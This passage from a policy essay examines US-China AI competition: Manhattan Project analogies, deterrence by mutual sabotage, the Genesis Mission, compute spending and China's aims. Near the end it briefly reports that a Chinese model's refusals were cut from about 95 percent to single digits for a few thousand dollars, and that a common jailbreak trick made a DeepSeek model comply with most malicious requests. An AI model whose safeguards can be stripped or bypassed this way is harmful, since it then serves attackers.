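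This is the least convincing part of the paper. A secret desert laboratory might stand out, but superintelligence could also come from companies that keep improving their commercial products. METR's 2026 study at Anthropic, which found that AI was speeding up research at a company that sells AI to the public, suggests that this route is at least as likely as a secret laboratory. An inspector would then have to decide which ordinary-looking training run should not be allowed. A government could also put chips in an old steelworks, where high electricity use would attract little attention. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

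They don't think an agreement would need much enforcement, because the danger of war and the risks of racing would deter cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, want penalties large enough to make cheating unattractive, such as severe economic sanctions, but say there are few concrete proposals.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who all had close ties to the industry and to Washington, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt, of the 2021 AI commission, and Wang, of Scale AI, had both done much to promote competition with China, but the paper warned against an outright bid for AI dominance and proposed relying on threats instead.

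Their reasoning resembles that of *The Manhattan Trap*. A country that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and still endangers its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, by means ranging from covert interference to physical damage. A Manhattan Project for AGI would invite such sabotage because it would reveal the ambition that rivals fear most, and its data centres would be hard to hide.

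Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the United States and China could keep the peace if each threatened to disable any AI project that brought the other close to dominance. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without destroying itself. If both governments know that such a project would be disabled, neither gains by trying. Both could keep using and improving AI below that point. The strategy also included measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy.

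Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies a response. For a country without nuclear weapons, the line may be building a bomb rather than using one, but even that is much clearer than any line in AI. A rival might not notice hidden or scattered computers, and even if it saw a data centre, it might not know how dangerous the models there were.

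A defender of the strategy replied beneath their article that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a clear red line. Such a programme would probably run for months, giving rivals time to detect and disrupt it. The defender also argued, as does AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that such research could turn a lead of a few months into dominance.

Fully automated research is a better red line than "superintelligence", but a laboratory can approach it gradually, as Anthropic's partly automated research already shows. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge when humans no longer played an important part in the research. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to advanced AI development, points to an assumption that both deterrence and an enforced moratorium must make, that there is a level of progress outsiders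 can detect and stop in time.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Sabotage might also fail, and a determined country could rebuild. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, conceals how advanced they are and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

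Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if defences improved enough to stop covert methods from working, only open military attack would remain, and a mistaken report about one data centre could start a war. They also argue that sabotage would delay dangerous AI without preventing it, because it can't stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. They still think a delay might be useful, because it would give governments time to cooperate. They leave open whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

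Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. It adds that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but not stability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default and describes their stability as very uncertain.

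Two of these critics later worked on ways to make a rival's progress less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's head start would have less reason to race or attack. This approach would work only if a country could survive that head start, which those who believe in a decisive advantage deny.

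### Whose payoffs, and whose beliefs

All of these arguments treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. One reader of *The Manhattan Trap* objected that joint restraint might be best for citizens even when the state preferred to win. If the leaders in the illustrative example valued winning at 50 instead of 10, they would race alone unless the risk of catastrophe was above one in three, while their citizens would want them to stop at 9 percent. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a danger, but the people who expected to hold it might see it as a benefit. Company executives also have reason to continue, since they gain from a successful product and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

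Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. Their own argument appeals to governments' self-interest instead, so it works only if leaders believe that the danger to their own country is real. Officials who think of AI mainly as a source of cheap labour and economic growth may not see that danger.

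Both governments need to be convinced. Suppose American leaders believe the lower risks in the example, 5 and 10 percent, and Chinese leaders believe the higher ones, 15 and 20 percent. The Americans race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer joint restraint, but if they know the Americans will race, they race too, because they expect −20 from racing and −23.5 from holding back. Perfect inspection would only confirm that the other side was racing. AI Frontiers' shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap* therefore recommends that American and Chinese officials and technical experts start by discussing the dangers and develop ways to check compliance as they go.

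## Washington adopts the comparison, 2025 and 2026

On 28 February 2025, US energy secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Leslie Groves had built his uranium plants. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). At a news conference that day, he called it "Manhattan Project 2" and said that winning this race was as critical as winning the first, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. Days later, *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI would invite sabotage.

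The comparison was a natural one for Wright because his department runs the national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites. He made it at a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", where scientists from nine laboratories spent a day trying out AI models on research problems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy spending, appeared beside Wright.

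Wright announced that his department would promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. He later wrote on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

### A race for customers

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the introduction calls for winning it as the country won the space race. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and more government purchases of it, especially by the Pentagon.

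Several officials did not expect AGI soon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's."

This is a race for customers. A country that comes second loses sales and influence but can catch up later, so the argument doesn't depend on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage or being able to control a superintelligence. It also gives little reason for a crash programme. Selling American chips to China could even count as winning, although Dario Amodei would see it as conceding the race.

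Foreign readers of the plan could not be expected to know which race it referred to. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. That is only one person's remark, but it describes the harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared from race rhetoric.

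### What companies asked for

Companies were using the race argument against particular laws before Trump returned to office. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, the first American proposal to require safety tests before developers released powerful models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI."

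Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The China argument may have helped build opposition to it, but he did not base his decision on that argument.

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China will achieve global dominance and the West will not. For someone who believes this, even a short delay could be too risky. But this is a reason to oppose a particular law only if the law would slow American companies enough to matter, and the slogan on the website included no estimate of the delay. If safety work slows developers as little as Astral Codex Ten argued, a requirement to test the most expensive models would hardly affect the race.

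Alexandr Wang wanted the government to buy AI as well as deregulate it. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang's company, Scale AI, already sold its services to the Pentagon. So did Palantir, whose chief executive had made a similar case for military AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

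Wang's views went beyond a sales pitch. In March 2025 he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed an outright bid for dominance. By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was warning about AI that improves itself without limits. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Fear of AI that nobody controls is consistent with wanting American forces to lead in AI, but the phrase "win the AI war" conveys only the wish to lead.

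OpenAI used the argument most broadly. By Transformer's count, its comments on the forthcoming Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. It said it wanted AI built on democratic principles to prevail over authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. On copyright, it argued that America would lose if Chinese developers could train on any data and American developers could not. That would be a disadvantage, but companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips could also pay for licences.

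Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about export controls from the same race. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models, but either could still be right.

The industry then took the argument into elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million. It backs candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta set up two super PACs of its own and also funds the American Edge Project, whose 2025 advertisements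 warned of a race with China.

The American Edge Project's chief executive argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China pull ahead. Complying with many different laws is expensive, especially for a small company, but a single federal law would remove that expense just as well as having no law.

Some of the people who made these arguments now hold public office. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, who promoted the US-China commission's AGI programme in 2024, became an under secretary of state. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, became the president's science adviser. In November 2025, Trump gave him a leading role in the official project that came closest to the Manhattan Project in name.

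### What the Genesis Mission order does

Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale to Apollo.

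The mission is meant to speed up science. The order requires the Energy Department to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. An AI agent on such a platform might propose a new alloy, simulate it, have a robot make a sample, and use the measurements to choose the next one. The Action Plan had already called high-quality scientific data a "national strategic asset", and Hendrix (2025) connects that phrase with the mission in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*.

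Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers, and 120 days to choose the first data and models. Within 270 days he had to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. Kratsios provides general leadership and coordinates the agencies, while Wright's department carries out most of the work. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

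The order never mentions AGI. AI companies take part as partners and continue to sell their models to everyone else. The order does not merge them, pool their chips or confine their researchers to a secure site, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a national project to do. It also does not give the mission's purchases priority over other customers', as the US-China commission's DX rating would have. The security rules cover federal data and the people who use the platform, so they would not stop a spy from stealing OpenAI's or Anthropic's methods.

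The mission may still help someone build AGI. The order is meant to speed up "AI development" as well as widen AI's use, and it lists semiconductors among its priority fields. But the government could achieve everything in the order without building a system that matches people at all intellectual tasks.

### The mission's first year

By November 2026, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and had expanded its list to 33 challenges, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year. One project aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid situations in 24 hours. Another applies AI to the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants.

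The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 more advanced projects that share $159 million. All are ambitious scientific tools for particular fields, including a digital copy of an experimental fusion machine, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and tools to design chips for space and extreme cold.

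So far the mission has mostly produced grants, partnerships, a computer and the first version of the platform, which is a reasonable start for what Gil calls a "decade-long endeavor". Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the official aim is to double scientific productivity within ten years. Success will be hard to verify, because counting papers or patents does not measure how much people have learned.

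The department's use of "Super Intelligence" could easily mislead a reader, because the term is a new official name for AI. A "Super Intelligence" model of the electricity grid, for example, is a specialised AI model. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use the term for AI in official documents. "It's not artificial, it's super," he later explained. Giella found that some agencies still write "AI".

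The order provided no money, and it makes the work subject to congressional appropriations in seven places. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* lists $320 million in awards for the platform and a $294 million call for research teams. Most of that came from the department's regular budget. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Companies pledged another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

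For 2027, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* requested $1.2 billion for a new office to oversee the mission. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the administration also wanted to cut the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion. Together the two offices would have received only about $90 million more than the Office of Science had in 2026. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

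The same budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation by 55 percent. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 million bet to supercharge science faces spending headwinds* quotes a former official who worries about combining that cut with the Genesis awards, since the foundation paid for much of the research behind today's AI.

Both houses of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The House spending bill gave the new office nothing and increased the Office of Science's budget instead. The bill came from the subcommittee that Fleischmann chaired when he joined Wright at Oak Ridge. A Senate draft allowed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. In November 2026 Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress. Groves got his money more easily because most members of Congress voted for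 it without knowing what it was for.

### A project on the old scale

The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $22 billion in 2008 prices. Consumer prices have since risen by roughly half, so the total would now be about $33 billion. But the economy has grown much faster than prices. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, measures the country's effort by each programme's share of national output in its most expensive year.

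The last row of the table applies their shares to an economy of $32 trillion, a round figure for 2026.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total in 2026 prices, roughly | $33 billion | $150 billion |
| Peak share of national output | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| That share of the 2025 economy, per year | $122 billion | $244 billion |
| That share of a $32 trillion economy, per year | $128 billion | $256 billion |

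Aschenbrenner put Apollo's peak share at 0.4 percent. The figures probably differ because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending at the time, and Apollo was only part of it.

By this measure the Genesis Mission is small. Even if the agencies and companies spent their entire $7.5 billion in one year, that would be about 6 percent of a Manhattan Project at its peak.

Private companies already spend far beyond the scale of the two government projects. Microsoft and three other companies spent $350 billion or more on AI in 2025, almost three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Early in 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast roughly $500 billion in combined capital spending for the year, which is about twice Apollo's share even without Microsoft. Some of that money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the rest serves existing customers, so the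 total can't be counted as spending on AGI. But it is hard to argue that AI is short of money by the standards of the 1940s or 1960s.

A state project could still put most of the country's AI chips to work on one model, which separate companies can't do. Berg and Ho estimated that such a model's training run could use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. They also assumed that the chips would run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

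They then made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales and pooling the American share of the chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025. They thought a national project could reach this size about two years earlier than existing trends would.

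Most of the gain would come from pooling companies' hardware. Berg and Ho expected American companies to buy about $230 billion of hardware a year anyway, nearly as much as the Apollo share. They calculated that a merger alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring it forward by about a year. Companies have spent more than Berg and Ho expected, so the case for public money is now weaker, but a merger could still have a large effect.

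Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho thought. Running 27 million H100s in 2025 servers would take about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho arrive at 7.4 gigawatts, still more than New York City's average use, partly by assuming later chips will be more efficient. They also appear to count only 40 percent of each chip's power, because the chips would work at 40 percent of maximum speed. But a chip waiting for data can still draw much of its full power. If they counted each chip's full power, the run would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the new gas-fired capacity they expected to supply it.

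They also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers have to test their methods in a series of smaller runs before they risk an enormous one. Even with more money, developers couldn't run all of those tests at once.

### Whether the biggest run wins

The case for pooling chips depends on a much larger training run producing a much better model than a rival's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, where he wrote that recent gains in model capabilities have come mostly from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

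Epoch AI estimates that xAI had used four times that much computing for Grok 3, released in early 2025. The run that Berg and Ho imagined would be at least 2,000 times as large as those Claude runs, and might well produce a better model than anyone has now. But a laboratory whose methods are ten times as efficient as a rival's can match it with a tenth of the chips, so a country with the world's largest data centre could still fall behind.

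By 1943 the Manhattan Project's scientists knew that enough uranium-235 would make a bomb. Their bottleneck was producing it, which they could do by spending money on the plants at Oak Ridge. The bottleneck for AGI is better algorithms, and spending more on those does not yield them at a predictable rate.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them, and every experiment uses chips. The 2 × 10²⁹ operations in Berg and Ho's estimate would be enough for 2,000 runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A national project might gain more from those experiments than from one very large model, provided it had enough good ideas to test and enough researchers, human or AI, to learn from the results.

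Kaplan's account therefore supports export controls, which limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run. It also strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for guarding algorithmic secrets, because anyone who stole a method would gain the result of thousands of experiments without needing the chips to run them.

SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026 unless California had lowered the threshold.

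## Whether China is racing to AGI, and how large the American lead is

In 2024 Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI. He could have meant the Chinese government, Chinese companies or both, and any of them could be racing with no real chance of winning. An American crash programme makes sense as a response only if someone in China is trying to build AGI and could build it first.

The Chinese government's aims are the hardest to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes. These show what leaders want ministries and companies to do, but they would not reveal a secret programme, just as Roosevelt's speeches did not reveal Los Alamos.

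### What the Chinese government is doing

China's most comprehensive AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI across industries. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the 2015 Internet+ campaign, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this wording as a sign that the government has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term is ambiguous, so the plan may not be referring to AGI in the American sense. Either way, the wording is weaker than that of the government's 2017 AI plan, which set dates and targets in yuan.

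The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its wording. Berg and Ho found that most of the gain from an American national project would come from pooling companies' hardware. China has far fewer chips, so it would have even more reason to pool them if it wanted to train the largest possible model.

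Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2025. They reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. It was unclear whether China's top leaders even wanted AGI. The leaders were helping companies of all sizes get data and computing power, and had passed a law that promised private firms stronger protection.

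China has its own precedent, the state programme known as "two bombs, one satellite", which produced nuclear weapons, missiles and the first Chinese satellite. President Xi Jinping has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms but has announced nothing like it for AGI.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The countries that used those inventions best benefited more than the countries that had them first.

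Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the strongest conclusion from this evidence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he calls the story of a US-China race for dominance a fiction. He argues, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

The fiction he describes is narrower than the title suggests. He and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals in AI and will remain so for now. His argument rests on the lack of Chinese policies that fit the story, and the evidence mostly supports him on this point.

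### What Chinese companies want

Helberg was closer to the truth about Chinese companies. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their budgets are much smaller than their American competitors'. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

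Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Someone who believes this has reason to spend on robots the money that an American laboratory would spend on a larger language model. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration" instead.

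Chan attributes this to Beijing's priorities and to limits on the resources companies can get. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, likewise says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chip shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies might start racing as soon as they had enough chips. A supporter of export controls could then argue that the controls are keeping China from racing.

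### State money and free models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China made the most detailed official case that China is a dangerous rival in their joint report of 20 November 2026. They spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises cases of Chinese models in products that millions of people use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the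 preceding year.

The House Homeland Security Committee also says that leading Chinese developers lose heavily on their low prices and stay in business with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning customers would find it hard to leave.

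The evidence that US companies use Chinese models is strong, because it comes from the companies' own documents and briefings. The evidence about Beijing's purposes is harder to check. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that part of it comes from classified briefings. Taken at face value, it shows that Beijing wants foreign customers to depend on Chinese technology. The select committee announced the report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report's five main findings do not include a claim that China is trying to build AGI.

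Open release is hard to reconcile with the theory that China is racing to build a decisive weapon. A government that expected one model to give it power over every other country would be unlikely to encourage companies to release it for anyone, including the Pentagon, to download. China could release its second-best models and keep the best secret, and Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving toward this. But in November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

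The committees also cite a September advisory in which three American security agencies accuse six leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. Distillation shows how badly these companies want to catch up, but it is less useful for overtaking because it requires a better model to copy.

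### Beijing's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists large computing clusters and chip design among the other targets. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls would not cover anything already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that one stated aim was to prevent the misuse of AI that can write malicious software by itself.

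Chinese officials had been considering limits for months. In July they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about curbing overseas access to China's most advanced models. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

This is the best public evidence that Beijing has begun to treat its leading models as strategic assets. It also weakens one of Rendall and colleagues' arguments from that same month. They doubted a race was under way partly because they did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Still, a government can guard a valuable technology without believing that it leads to superintelligence. The same proposals cover solar power and biotechnology, and the ministry said most AI technology would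 remain free to export.

In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called for openness and sharing in AI, and then for security and control, which leaves room for either policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the pairing as a standard official formula and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Measuring the lead

American estimates of how far US models lead Chinese ones have varied widely. A 2025 House report on DeepSeek put the lead at about three months, rejecting the usual figure of 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress.

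The gap is shorter in some skills. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee says that five months later an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume China was safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

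These comparisons only cover models that outsiders can test, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. For some dangers the size of the gap hardly matters. A criminal can break into a bank without the best model, for example. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhipu's model originally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, and that an estimated $4,400 of work cut that rate to between 3 and 6 percent.

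The American lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans under which Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's position is better than that because its companies also use American chips. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one.

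The gap in investment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic says Beijing has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and semiconductors over the years. Three American companies forecast about $500 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, though not all of it is for AI.

An advantage in computing power can be converted very roughly into a lead in time. If algorithms become four times as efficient every year, as Dario Amodei estimated in 2025, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power can train a given model about 20 months later. Astral Codex Ten also gives a lag of one to two years, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months.

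Copying probably explains much of the difference. Chinese developers learn from published research, distil American models and rent American chips in other countries. Another reason may be that the best models need less computing power than people thought, as Jared Kaplan's account of recent Claude models suggests.

On these figures, a Chinese company is unlikely to get to AGI first, but it could. China would have to overcome a lag of several months and a large shortage of chips, perhaps through a better algorithm or a theft that American companies failed to notice. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader may pull further ahead. Even so, a seven-month lead leaves little margin for a developer that hopes to spend six months making AI safe.

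### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that the US government could make the American lead much longer. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to have transformed the economy and the balance of power.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American laboratory makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules for AI, and most of the world uses American systems.

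In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese data centres and models win customers in poorer countries, much as Huawei's telephone equipment did.

Computing power determines which future arrives, because laboratories need chips for experiments and better AI then speeds up the research. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up because they have found ways around American export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not import, which is possible because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic asks Congress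 and the administration to close these gaps, make distillation clearly illegal and promote exports of American AI.

The target is plausible on the rough conversion above. If a tenfold advantage in chips gives a 20-month lead and copying has cut that lead to seven months, stopping the copying would restore a lead within Anthropic's range. But distillation needs only a model's answers, which a company that sells AI to the public has to provide. Laboratories can ban suspicious accounts, but they have to pick out a few dishonest customers among millions of honest ones.

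Anthropic also expects a close race to make AI less safe by pushing companies to release models without careful tests and making governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

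Anthropic makes Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, without the government project, and its version shares a weakness with his. The first scenario gives democracies "breathing room" to write rules, but no laboratory in it slows down, and nobody loses control of AI in either scenario. Anthropic also leaves out the possibility that a government falling steadily further behind might attack, which was what worried Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman most. The paper does not include a third scenario in which both countries agree to go slower, although Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better from a position of strength.

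The paper rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. Lawfare makes the same objection to the White House's comparison with the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon. Anthropic still considers the contest urgent, because it expects the policies of 2026 to decide who leads.

### What safety rules would cost

If the lead is short, a government might fear that safety rules would erase it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to estimate the cost of California's and New York's rules and of proposed federal ones. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic dangers and report the results.

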